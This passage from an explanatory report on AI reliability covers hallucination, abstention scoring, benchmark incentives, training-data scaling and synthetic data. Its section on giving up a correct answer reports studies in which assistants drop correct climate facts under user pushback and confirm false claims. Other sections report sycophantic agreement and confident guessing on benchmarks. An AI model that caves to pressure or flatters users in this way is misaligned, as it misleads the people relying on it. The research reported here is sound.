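A gentler method corrected only the wrong words in the model's own answers, then trained the model's self-judgment at several points along the way. After a final stage that rewarded good decisions about when to answer, the model answered 69.2% of new questions correctly and its self-judgment score reached 0.809. It still judged that it could answer 43% of the questions it got wrong, down from 68% for the original model.

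### Missing knowledge or a poor decision to answer

Nguyen and colleagues describe hallucination as a failure of control rather than of knowledge, because the hidden state already contains the information needed to decline. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) offers some support. The study covered twelve models from four families, using 1,200 real Polish people and cities and 240 invented ones. In all four families, probes could distinguish real names from invented ones before the answer began, but only Gemma 4 12B declined questions without special intervention.

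Strengthening or weakening a single familiarity signal in that model could raise the refusal rate for well-known names from 24% to 100%, or cut the rate for unknown names from 73% to zero. But a familiarity signal is evidently not enough to make a model abstain, since Qwen3-14B answered confidently throughout and was right only 16% of the time about even the most popular tenth of names.

In Kazei's experiments on Qwen3-1.7B, such a push to the model's hidden state could make every answer open with the words of a refusal, but only about a third of those answers were refusals. Forcing the model to start with the same words, without changing its hidden state, worked equally well. A push in the opposite direction turned most refusals into invented answers and left correct answers intact. The signal seems to control how an answer starts and to have little effect on what the model knows.

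Still, the signals are often wrong. In the Karpathy case, the model's "known" features were active although it lacked the fact. The commit-abstain margin misranks nearly one pair of questions in five, and the trained network makes the wrong decision 18.6% of the time. Better decisions about whether to answer also cannot supply facts missing from the training data. An invented fact usually requires both a gap in knowledge and a failure to act on that gap, and these experiments mostly concern the failure to act.

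They also cover only some kinds of error. Nguyen and colleagues left out wrong answers to answerable questions, such as when a real person's birthday is, though these errors are a large part of the problem for users. Like semantic entropy, a probe may miss a popular myth that the model has learned thoroughly.

Almost all the models were small and open, because researchers need access to a model's internal numbers. Apart from Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose size Anthropic has not published, the largest had 35 billion parameters. In four of the five families that Nguyen and colleagues compared, the larger model answered fewer unanswerable questions, so the 27% average may be too high for today's strongest systems.

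Post-training may matter as much as size. Kazei found that the signal of whether an answer would be right was much stronger in Llama 3.2 3B than in models of similar size. The developers of the Llama 3 family had trained it to decline questions that it answered confidently but wrongly. The comparison involves too few models to show that this training strengthened the signal.

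## Tests and ratings that reward confident answers, 2024 to 2026

In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three assistants what "PGGB" stands for. The correct answer was the Production Guild of Great Britain. None of the assistants abstained. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

Small open models often have an internal signal that a name is unfamiliar but answer anyway. Kalai and colleagues think assistants keep guessing partly because of how developers score them. Developers compare versions of a model by their test results, and most tests give "I don't know" a zero, the same as a wrong answer.

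### When guessing pays

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns none. If each wrong answer loses a point instead, guessing earns 0.3 − 0.7, or −0.4, on average, so the model scores higher by abstaining.

For a chance p of being right and a penalty of L points per error, the average score of a guess is:

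p − L(1 − p)

This is above zero when p is greater than L/(1 + L). Kalai and colleagues call that value the threshold, t.

| Penalty per error, L | Threshold, t | Average score of a guess with a 30% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.3 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.4 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.8 |
| 9 | 90% | −6.0 |

A test can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving t points for an abstention, where t is the threshold, and nothing for an error. With a threshold of 75%, a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0.75 and an error 0. Subtracting 0.75 from each score and dividing by 0.25 gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −3 for an error, which is the scale with a penalty of 3.

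Accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly, has a threshold of zero. Kalai and colleagues prove that on a test marked only right or wrong, abstaining is never the best choice, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, because some answer always has at least a small chance of being right and an abstention scores nothing. A model that guesses the birthdays of 3,650 strangers will get about ten right, so it will score higher than a model that declines every question, even though it also states about 3,640 false dates.

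The team examined ten tests that appear on influential leaderboards or have their own. Only WildBench, which scores answers to real users' requests from 1 to 10, gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even there, "I don't know" might score 3 or 4 because it doesn't help the user, while a fair answer with some invented facts could score 5 or 6. SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 software problems, gives a model zero whether it submits a faulty repair or admits that it couldn't solve the problem.

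Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 difficult academic questions, also reports calibration, but calibration doesn't measure hallucination either. A model that got every question wrong and gave its confidence as 0% each time would be perfectly calibrated.

The survey is good evidence of what the tests reward, but weaker evidence of how much of an assistant's guessing they cause, because the team did not train one model under two scoring rules and compare the results. Three of the four authors work or used to work for OpenAI, which decides for itself which scores to pursue.

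### Two models on SimpleQA

SimpleQA, which OpenAI researchers published in 2024, has 4,326 short factual questions. One asks in which years the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice president. A language model grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Developers often report only the share of correct answers, although the researchers intended otherwise.

Kalai and colleagues use two small OpenAI models to show that accuracy doesn't distinguish wrong answers from unanswered questions. The last column gives the score with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, which is right answers minus wrong ones.

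| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |

By accuracy, the older o4-mini is slightly better. But it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

When the team repeated the test for the *Nature* article, o4-mini's accuracy was 20.6% and GPT-5-mini's was 16.0%. They then added a line to every question saying that only correct answers would earn credit, so the model should guess if unsure. GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8% while o4-mini's barely changed, at 20.2%, which indicates that GPT-5-mini's lower score without the instruction reflected more caution rather than less knowledge.

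The second run also shows that GPT-5-mini had mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong. When told to guess, it abstained on 1.5% of questions instead of 63.2%. Its right answers rose by about 6 percentage points and its wrong ones by about 56, so only around one in eleven of the extra guesses was correct. For most users, "I don't know" would have been a better response to those questions.

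### Stating the penalty in the question

Ordinary test questions don't include the penalty, if any, for a wrong answer, so a model can't take it into account. Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics", which put the scoring rule in the question. A student who knows an exam's marking scheme can likewise leave blanks when wrong answers lose marks and guess freely when they don't.

They tested the idea on SimpleQA with four leading models of the time, asking whether a developer looking at the scores would want to adopt a simple technique against hallucination. With this technique, the model answered each question twice, independently, and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained.

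When the questions were in their usual form, this check cut wrong answers in all four models but also lowered their accuracy. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. In a second round, the questions stated a reward for abstaining that was equivalent to a penalty of 1 per error. The table shows each figure without and with the check. The wrong-answer column is calculated from the published scores.

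| Model | Accuracy, usual questions | Wrong answers, usual questions | Score with the rule stated, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.28 → 0.09 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.44 → 0.14 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.47 → 0.15 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.30 → 0.20 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

Most of this reversal comes from the penalty itself, more than from telling the models about it. When the team applied the same penalty to answers from models that had not been told about it, the check still raised Gemini's score from 0.43 to 0.52. Telling the models did improve their behavior, though. With a penalty of 1 and no check, Grok 4 scored 0.02 on the usual questions and 0.22 on questions that stated the rule.

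When the stated penalty was zero, the team used a different check. Abstaining is pointless without a penalty, so they had the model choose the better of its two answers instead. This also helped slightly, raising Gemini's accuracy from 0.71 to 0.73. A second attempt can therefore be useful under either rule, but the result doesn't show that one fixed technique for abstaining can avoid losing accuracy.

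Harsher penalties showed that the models were overconfident. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by declining every question. A negative score with a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right, even though the instructions made answering worthwhile only above that level. The models generally abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough.

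Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that questions without a stated confidence threshold are closer to real life, because people seldom give one. The right threshold also depends on the subject. Inventing an expansion of an acronym does less harm than inventing a weight limit for an elevator, and a weight limit that is too high is worse than one that is too low. Sorting responses into right, wrong and abstained leaves out useful answers such as "I would guess 1832, but check". The team ran each model on its default settings, so the table does not show which of the four is best.

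A model could learn to abstain when a question mentions a penalty for wrong answers and keep guessing when it doesn't. Open rubrics would then improve test scores without making ordinary conversations more reliable, unless developers also measured how the model behaves when no penalty is mentioned.

### Reasoning models and rewards for abstaining

Reinforcement learning can build the same incentive into training. If the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else, an attempt that ends in "I don't know" always scores 0, and the algorithm makes such answers rarer.

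OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, published in April 2025, showed that better reasoning could come with more false answers. On PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures, the earlier reasoning model o1 was right 47% of the time and hallucinated 16% of the time, while o3 was right 59% of the time and hallucinated 33% of the time. OpenAI said that o3 made more claims, and so made more right ones as well as more wrong ones. The smaller o4-mini was right less often than either model, at 36%, and hallucinated more often, at 48%.

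The card didn't establish the cause, since the models differed in many ways. Song, Shi and Zhao tested one possible cause, reinforcement learning, in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025). They wrote mathematics problems that were unsolvable because information was missing or ambiguous. For example, a problem might give a train's departure time and the distance but not its speed, then ask when it arrives. In some cases, ordinary reinforcement learning made models more than 80% less likely to decline to answer such problems.

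When the researchers made 10% of the training problems unsolvable and treated admitting this as the correct response, the models regained much of their ability to decline to answer. They lost little accuracy on solvable problems, and the improvement carried over to factual questions. Because the training differed mainly in this one way, the experiment is better evidence about the effect of rewards than a comparison of finished products.

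Another approach changes the reward. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a false answer, the same scale as the penalty of 1 above. This reduced hallucinations by 28.9% compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. If a model answers a question correctly in three out of ten attempts, it averages −0.4 points, so training pushes it towards abstaining. If it is right in eight out of ten, it averages 0.6 and training pushes it towards answering.

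Such a reward can strengthen abstention only if some of the model's attempts already end in "I don't know", so developers may first need to supply examples. The size of the penalty also matters. A penalty of 9 for a wrong answer would discourage a model from giving an answer that was right 85% of the time, which might suit a question about drug doses but would be too strict for a pub quiz.

A model that reasons before answering can still abstain instead of guessing. GPT-5-thinking-mini and o4-mini both reason first, but GPT-5-thinking-mini abstained on about half of the questions in SimpleQA and o4-mini on almost none.

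### Giving up a correct answer

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, can also lead a model to state a falsehood just after giving the right answer. Human ratings can encourage sycophancy, much as accuracy scores encourage guessing. If raters prefer a response that politely agrees with a user's mistaken belief over one that corrects it, and do so often enough, preference optimization makes the model more likely to agree.

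Sharma, Tong and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that a response was more likely to be chosen over another if it matched the user's views. People sometimes rated a well-written sycophantic response above a correct one, and so did models trained to imitate human ratings. In a later study of sycophancy, described in an expert comment from Science Media Centre Spain, users liked and trusted agreeable systems more. Constant agreement also made people surer of their ideas, including wrong ones, and less likely to correct their mistakes.

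In November 2026, UNESCO, the UN agency for education and science, and University College London published a large test of what assistants know about climate change and whether they stand by it. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), which carries the UN's report, the researchers challenged correct answers from 15 models, first by simply disagreeing, then by claiming expertise, and finally by presenting made-up evidence.

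Every model changed some answers under pressure. *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information* (Heath, 2026) reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points. About eight in ten of the changed answers changed at the first objection, before the user had given any reason. In an interview, the lead author at UNESCO said that models reversed themselves in eight out of ten cases of pushback, a much stronger claim than the written finding supports.

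Accounts also differ on how many of the models gave in. Heath reports that after repeated prompting, every model confirmed false statements, including that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change. Global Issues reports that only some of them endorsed such statements.

Changing an answer is sometimes reasonable, because a user who objects may know something relevant. Suppose a model's confidence in its answer is 95%, or odds of 19 to 1. If users are four times as likely to object to a wrong answer as to a right one, an objection reduces those odds to 19 to 4, or about 83%. The model should lower its confidence but keep its answer. For a well-established fact, the starting odds are far higher, and a bare "I don't think that's right" should hardly matter. An objection that cites fabricated evidence is a harder test, since a model working from memory can't look up whether a study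 exists.

Missing knowledge explains little of these errors. *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* (Das, 2026) covered up to 33 models, nine datasets and 656 questions about climate policy. The best models answered 88% to 96% of textbook climate questions correctly, but scored 71% to 77% when judging whether a piece of evidence supported a claim. One set of questions asked whether two policies together would achieve more than, less than or the same as their separate effects. The models averaged 33.8%, about what random guessing among three options would give.

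Accuracy also varied by language. Global Issues gives averages of 88.6% in English, 83.6% in Hindi and Bengali, 81.4% in Urdu and 78.3% in Swahili. This is consistent with models learning facts from repetition, because the web has much less text in Swahili than in English. Models may also understand questions less well in some languages.

### Closed-book errors in late 2026

Climate textbooks cover widely repeated facts. For harder questions, the most informative current test is AA-Omniscience from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Models answer from memory, and the test measures both what they can recall and whether they abstain when they lack the answer (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering.

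The test produces three figures. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model gets right. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it applies a penalty of 1. The hallucination rate leaves out the right answers altogether:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

In an early round, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* counted only four models out of 40 with a net score above zero. Google's Gemini 3 Pro led with 13, ahead of Claude 4.1 Opus with 4.8. Gemini's accuracy was 54% and its hallucination rate was 88%. That rate covers only the 46% of questions Gemini didn't get right, so Gemini was wrong on about 40% of all questions. Subtracting 40 from 54 gives 14, close to the published score. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* explains the rate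 as wrong answers divided by all answers, which can't be right, because 54% and 88% add up to more than 100%.

Less than a year later, two models reached almost the same net score on this version of the test, one by answering more questions correctly and the other by making fewer errors. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives Google's new model a net score of 42, with an accuracy of 50% and a hallucination rate of 15%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 43, with an accuracy of 63% and a hallucination rate of 51%. Argon was wrong on about 7.5% of all questions and Astra on about 19%.

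Argon's accuracy was 4 points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's, and its rate of wrong answers was more than 30 points lower. Google changed much else between the two models, so this is not a controlled experiment. But it suggests that a large share of closed-book errors came from answering questions the model could have declined, and that a developer can remove most of those errors with only a modest loss of right answers.

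Artificial Analysis released version 1.1, with 3,000 questions, in October 2026. It removed questions that had become too easy or were already public, corrected ambiguous or mistaken ones, and added new ones. Most models score lower on the new version, so results from the two versions aren't comparable.

Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The difference means it was wrong on about 12% of the questions. It abstained or was partly right on about 9%, so its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among questions it didn't get fully right, is 12/21, or about 57%.

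Gemini 4 Carbon, Google's newer model, looks far better by that rate and worse by the other measures. At its medium reasoning setting, the rate is 4%, the lowest of any model. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports an accuracy of 58%, a rate of 11% and a net score of 54 at the high setting, which means Carbon was wrong on about 4.6% of all questions and left about 37% without a full answer. Gemini 4 Argon had an accuracy of 48%, a rate of 4% and a net score of 46.

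The rankings differ because the hallucination rate covers only the questions a model didn't get right. The more a model knows, the fewer and harder these questions are. A weaker model that got 20% right and 40% wrong, and abstained on the rest, would have a rate of 50%. That is lower than Fable's, although the weaker model would give more than three times as many wrong answers as Fable. Very small models can also score well. LFM3-1.7B, which has about 1.7 billion parameters, has a rate of 8%, and a program that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

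Someone choosing a model would want to know how many of its answers are wrong. Setting partly right answers aside, that is about 13% for Fable, 7% for Carbon at the high setting and 4% for Argon. Fable also answers many questions that the other two leave open. Which is better depends on what an error costs:

| Penalty per error | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
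| 0 (accuracy) | 79 | 58 | 48 |
| 1 (net score) | 67 | 54 | 46 |
| 3 | 43 | 44 | 42 |
| 9 | −29 | 17 | 30 |

The last two rows are calculated from rounded figures, so small differences are not meaningful. The models score about the same at a penalty of 3, and their order reverses at 9. The calculation also assumes that each model would answer the same questions whatever the penalty. On SimpleQA, models abstained more when the question stated a penalty, so Fable might do better than −29 if a user told it that errors would be heavily penalized.

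Even with the best of these results, Fable would give about 12 wrong answers to 100 questions of this difficulty, and readers might not be able to tell them from the 79 right ones by the wording. The questions are deliberately hard, so its error rate on everyday ones is probably much lower.

Artificial Analysis now includes the test in its main ranking, the Intelligence Index, which is close to what Kalai and colleagues asked for. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the index and avoiding hallucination for 5%. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and 25 incorrectly, and abstains on the other 25. Its hallucination rate is 50%, so it earns 5 points for accuracy and 2.5 for avoiding hallucination. If it instead guessed on those last 25 with a 30% chance of being right, its accuracy would rise to 57.5%, but its hallucination rate would reach 100%, and its total would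 fall from 7.5 points to 5.75.

Guessing still helps a model's score elsewhere in the same ranking. HLE-Diamond, a revised set of 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, makes up another 10% of the index and penalizes a wrong answer no more than an abstention.

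## How much human writing training needs, 2020 to 2026

A model is more likely to recall a fact that appears in more of its training documents, so developers have a reason to collect as much text as they can. In 2020, though, the standard advice was to spend extra computing power mainly on bigger models. Jared Kaplan and colleagues calculated that a developer with ten times the computing power should make the model 5.5 times larger but give it only 1.8 times as much text. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens, and so did most of its early rivals, including some with far more parameters.

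Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They concluded instead that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion, so ten times the computing power calls for about 3.2 times as much of each. Part of the disagreement arose because Kaplan's team judged short training runs by readings taken partway through longer ones, which made training on less text look worse than it was.

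### A formula for size and data

Hoffmann and colleagues summed up their results in a formula, known as a scaling law:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

- L is the loss, or the average −ln p penalty per token. Lower is better.
- E is the loss that even an ideal model would have, because nobody can predict every word that people write.
- N is the number of parameters. A and a determine how much loss comes from the model's limited size, and how fast it falls as the model grows.
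- D is the number of training tokens. B and b do the same for limited data.

The published values of the constants were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original results from the colors of dots in a chart and refitted the formula, getting E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658. The original calculation, which had stopped too early, implied about 70 training tokens per parameter. The corrected one implies about 20, which agrees with Hoffmann and colleagues' other two methods.

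The corrected formula also agrees with the results from Chinchilla, the model the researchers built to test their conclusion, which had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. The formula predicts a lower loss for Chinchilla (1.974) than for Gopher (2.000), an earlier model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. The two models took about the same amount of computation to train, but Chinchilla did better across a wide range of tests and took less computation to run.

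The formula also shows what happens if the model keeps growing but the data doesn't:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total loss, L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.037 | 0.075 | 1.929 |
| 7 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 0.016 | 0.075 | 1.909 |
| Unlimited | 1.4 trillion | 0 | 0.075 | 1.892 |
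| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.886 |

A model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens cannot reach a loss below 1.892, however large it is. A model ten times Chinchilla's size can get below that if it is also trained on ten times as much text.

The fourth row is probably too optimistic. Bryant and Liu (*Practical Scaling Laws*, 2026) point out that the formula can't represent overfitting, where a large model memorizes a small dataset and gets worse at predicting anything new. Their version adds a term that grows with model size and shrinks with the amount of unique data. Under this formula, each fixed dataset has a best model size, beyond which larger models do worse even with unlimited computing power. In their experiments on 60,000 images of handwritten digits, the best size was around 250,000 parameters. Their formula predicted held-out results better than competing formulas in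 16 of 18 comparisons, including all but one of those on language models.

A developer who runs short of text can also train on it more than once. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) describes a version of the scaling law in which each repeat is worth less than the one before:

effective tokens = U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))]

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* determines how quickly repeats lose their value. If R* is 15, four passes over a text are worth about 3.7 times as much as one pass, and forty passes are worth about 15 times as much. More passes can never raise the total above 16 times the value of one pass.

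### More text per parameter

Since 2022, developers have deliberately trained models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, explains that this produces a small model that is cheap to run. By the corrected formula, a model half the size of Chinchilla could match its loss with 3.6 trillion tokens, 2.6 times as many as Chinchilla used. Training would take about 30% more computation, but each answer afterwards would take about half as much. For a model with millions of users, the computation saved on answers soon exceeds the extra used in training.

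Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, has collected the ratios for models whose developers publish the parameters. The table combines some of these ratios with the figure for GPT-3 and one from *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence.

| Model | Year | Training tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 1.7 |
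| Chinchilla | 2022 | 20 |
| Llama 2-70B | 2023 | 29 |
| Llama 3-70B | 2024 | 214 |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | 2025 | 438 |
| K2-Horizon 32B | 2026 | 680 |

All of these models use every parameter for every token. Many recent models use only a fraction, so their ratio of training tokens to parameters depends on which parameters are counted. Kimi K2, a Chinese model from 2025, has 15.5 training tokens for each of its parameters but 484 for each parameter it uses on a given token. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found in August 2025 that the ratio of training tokens to parameters in use had grown by a factor of 3.1 each year since 2022.

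### When public text might run out

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, compared the supply of public human text with the growing demand for it. Their 2024 revision estimates the supply in three steps:

1. Count the text. Google's index has about 250 billion web pages, with about 7,000 bytes of plain text each and about 4 bytes per token. Multiplying these figures gives 440 trillion tokens. After allowing for the uncertainty in each figure, the team's median was 510 trillion, with a 95% interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.
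2. Remove poor text. Experiments with filtering suggested that developers could use 10% to 40% of it without losing much performance.
3. Allow for repetition. Several passes over the same text could make it worth three to five times as much.

This left an effective stock of around 400 trillion tokens. In a shorter summary, Villalobos and colleagues put it at about 300 trillion.

The largest training datasets had about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and had been growing by a factor of 2.4 a year. At that rate, they would reach 400 trillion in a little over four years. A second projection, based on the computing power developers would have, grew more slowly after about 2030. Combining the two gave a median date of 2028 for reaching 400 trillion, and Epoch AI gives 2026 to 2032 as an 80% confidence interval.

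These dates depend on past growth continuing and on developers using about 20 tokens per parameter. If they used five times as many, the text would run out about a year earlier. Demand grows so fast that doubling the stock of text would delay the date by less than ten months. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that adding everything on social media and messaging apps would gain about a year and a half, but it would seriously harm users' privacy. Paying people to write more would hardly help either. Ten million people typing for eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

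By late 2026, no published dataset had come close to the full stock. If the trend had continued from 10 trillion tokens, the largest dataset would now have about 58 trillion. Meta reported about 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout in April 2025, which was ahead of the trend, but this year's published figures are lower. Four of the K2-Horizon models trained on 22 trillion tokens. *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion for a model that is strong in Korean. About 70% of that text came from a collection that the chip company Nvidia had assembled and released.

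The leading American companies reveal much less. EU law requires a public summary of training data, but the highest category on the form is "more than 10 trillion tokens". OpenAI ticked that category for GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic ticked it for Claude Opus 5 in its *Training Data Summary* (2026), so either company could have used 11 trillion tokens or 100 trillion. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, which grades these summaries from A+ to F, gives both a D+ for usefulness.

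The forecast has not yet come true or failed, since 2026 is only the start of its range. In 2025, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* still listed data availability as a potential challenge, though Epoch AI expected models to keep scaling until 2030. Developers may also have less text than the forecast assumed. *It's All Training* (2026) reports that some website owners now take measures to keep their content out of training datasets.

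Developers have turned to synthetic data well before using up the web. Meta said in 2024 that it had pretrained Llama 3.1 without any text from other language models, whereas about 10 trillion of K2-Horizon's 22 trillion tokens are synthetic. The other 12 trillion are about 4% of the smaller estimate of the effective stock. K2-Horizon's developers used synthetic data because they wanted material that is scarce on the web, especially written-out reasoning.

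### Model collapse

If models learn from text that other models wrote, errors could build up. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues drew wide attention to "model collapse", in which models trained on the output of earlier models gradually lose information about the original data.

A simple example without language shows how it happens. You draw 100 numbers from a normal distribution (a bell curve) and calculate their mean and variance (the average squared distance from the mean). You then discard those numbers, draw 100 new ones from a normal distribution with that mean and variance, and repeat.

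The calculated variance is on average 1% too small, because a sample's numbers are closer, overall, to their own mean than to the true mean. The next round starts from the narrower curve and loses another 1% on average. After 100 rounds, the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37% of the original. The median is lower, at about 13%, because a few runs with unusually wide curves pull up the average. The mean also drifts, since nothing ties it to the original numbers.

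When language models learn from text written by earlier models, rare information disappears first. Suppose a fact appears in three of every 10,000 documents, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 10,000 new documents. There is about a 5% chance that none of them mentions the fact. If none does, a model trained only on those documents cannot recover the fact.

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) argues that model collapse depends on discarding the old data. When the researchers kept the real data and added synthetic data to it, collapse no longer occurred.

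The bell curve shows why. If we keep the first 100 numbers, add 100 new ones each round, and calculate the mean and variance from all of them, the expected variance falls by 1% in the first round, 0.25% in the second and 0.11% in the third. The total loss stays below 1.7% however many rounds follow, because each new batch is a smaller share of the data.

The web is more like the second case, since old pages mostly remain available when new ones appear. But *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that even if it doesn't collapse, a model trained on an accumulating mixture can do worse than one trained only on real data, because the synthetic share keeps growing. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) lists adding new real data in every round as another remedy. That would require people to keep writing and developers to distinguish human writing from a model's.

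Developers also choose what a model should write about when it generates training text, often give it a human document to work from, and may discard bad results. The bell-curve experiment includes none of these steps, so it is weak evidence of how their models will turn out.

### How developers make synthetic text

In the simplest method, a model rewrites a web page as a different kind of text, such as a list of questions and answers. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, generated over a trillion tokens to find out which choices matter. In controlled experiments, rewriting pages as tables, mathematics problems, FAQs or tutorials consistently gave better results than carefully selected web text or earlier synthetic methods. The dataset they built from these findings outperformed all existing synthetic datasets and cost up to 30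 times less to generate. People had still written the original pages, and the choice of original text to mix with the rewritten text substantially affected the results.

More synthetic text isn't always better. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) compares more than 1,000 models trained under the same procedure. The best share of rewritten text in the training data tended to settle at about 30%. Models trained only on synthetic textbooks had notably higher loss on many kinds of text, especially when the total amount of data was small. Using a model larger than about 8 billion parameters to write the synthetic text didn't necessarily help.

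The same experiments tested for collapse after a single round. Rewritten text caused no decline at foreseeable scales, but mixtures containing invented textbooks showed the pattern the theory predicts. This fits the bell-curve case, because a rewritten page is based on something a person wrote, while an invented textbook contains only what the model had already learned.

A second method is distillation, in which a new model learns from a stronger model's answers to questions. *It's All Training* objects that developers then have little control over the content beyond the question they ask. Its own dataset, SYNTH, starts from 58,000 Wikipedia articles. Models expanded these into almost 80 billion tokens of questions, reasoning and answers in eight languages, or about 1.4 million tokens per article. The seed contains very little human text, but the models that expanded it had learned to write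 from far larger collections.

A third method is to generate a lot of material and then filter it. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a model from the Russian company Yandex, distinguishes "semi-synthetic" data, which includes new or corrected solutions to existing problems, from fully synthetic data, in which a model writes the problems too. Software then removes duplicates and anything that overlaps with the tests used to evaluate the model. A stricter filter would also check the answers. If the right answer to a problem is known and a model reaches it in four of ten attempts, software can keep those four and discard the rest.

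K2-Horizon's developers mostly skipped that check. They had models write reasoning for 250 million mathematics problems and create 259 million programming tasks, but didn't compare the solutions with reference answers or run the code. They argue that each token in a document is a separate lesson, so an error such as 2 + 2 = 5 makes one token wrong but leaves the tokens around it useful.

This argument is persuasive for arithmetic, where many other examples will contradict the mistake, but less so for rare facts. If a synthetic biography gives the wrong birthday for someone whose birthday appears nowhere else, the model has only the wrong date to learn from.

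The developers worried more about repetition, because a model asked for a million programming tasks will write many that are nearly identical. They assembled each request from separately chosen attributes, which gave 66 billion possible combinations for programming tasks alone. For some of the data, they also had the model work from documents found in an index of 994 million web pages. They checked for repetition by compressing the data, since repetitive text takes up less space after compression. The final datasets compressed about as much as natural web text and code.

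People chose the attributes and the test, and wrote most of the pages in the index. Synthetic data has reduced the share of training text that people write directly, but models still need human writing as a starting point. Later training relies more on tasks and rewards, which need much less text.

### How much language a child hears

Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* that a child can learn a language from fewer than 100 million words, while language models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many and still do worse than people on many tests. The largest models are now trained on even more. At about 0.8 words per token, K2-Horizon's 22 trillion tokens are nearly 18 trillion words, or about 176,000 times the child's 100 million.

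In the BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, researchers train the best model they can on a fixed amount of text. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) describes its two main tracks, one allowing fewer than 100 million words and the other fewer than 10 million. Entrants compete on tests of grammar, among other things. The first round drew more than 30 entries, which Warstadt and colleagues used to compile advice on training with little data.

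The comparison is good evidence that learning a language doesn't require trillions of words, and that current training methods use text inefficiently. But children also see and touch the things people talk about, and they can ask questions and get corrections. They start with a brain that evolution has shaped, whereas a model's parameters usually start as random numbers. One BabyLM track lets a small model learn by interacting with a larger one, but the larger model was typically trained on far more words than any child has heard.

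A ten-year-old can speak fluently but lacks much of the knowledge users expect from an assistant, such as contract law. Better methods might teach a model grammar from 100 million words, but they couldn't teach it arbitrary facts missing from that text.

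## From human ratings to tasks a computer can mark, 2017 to 2026

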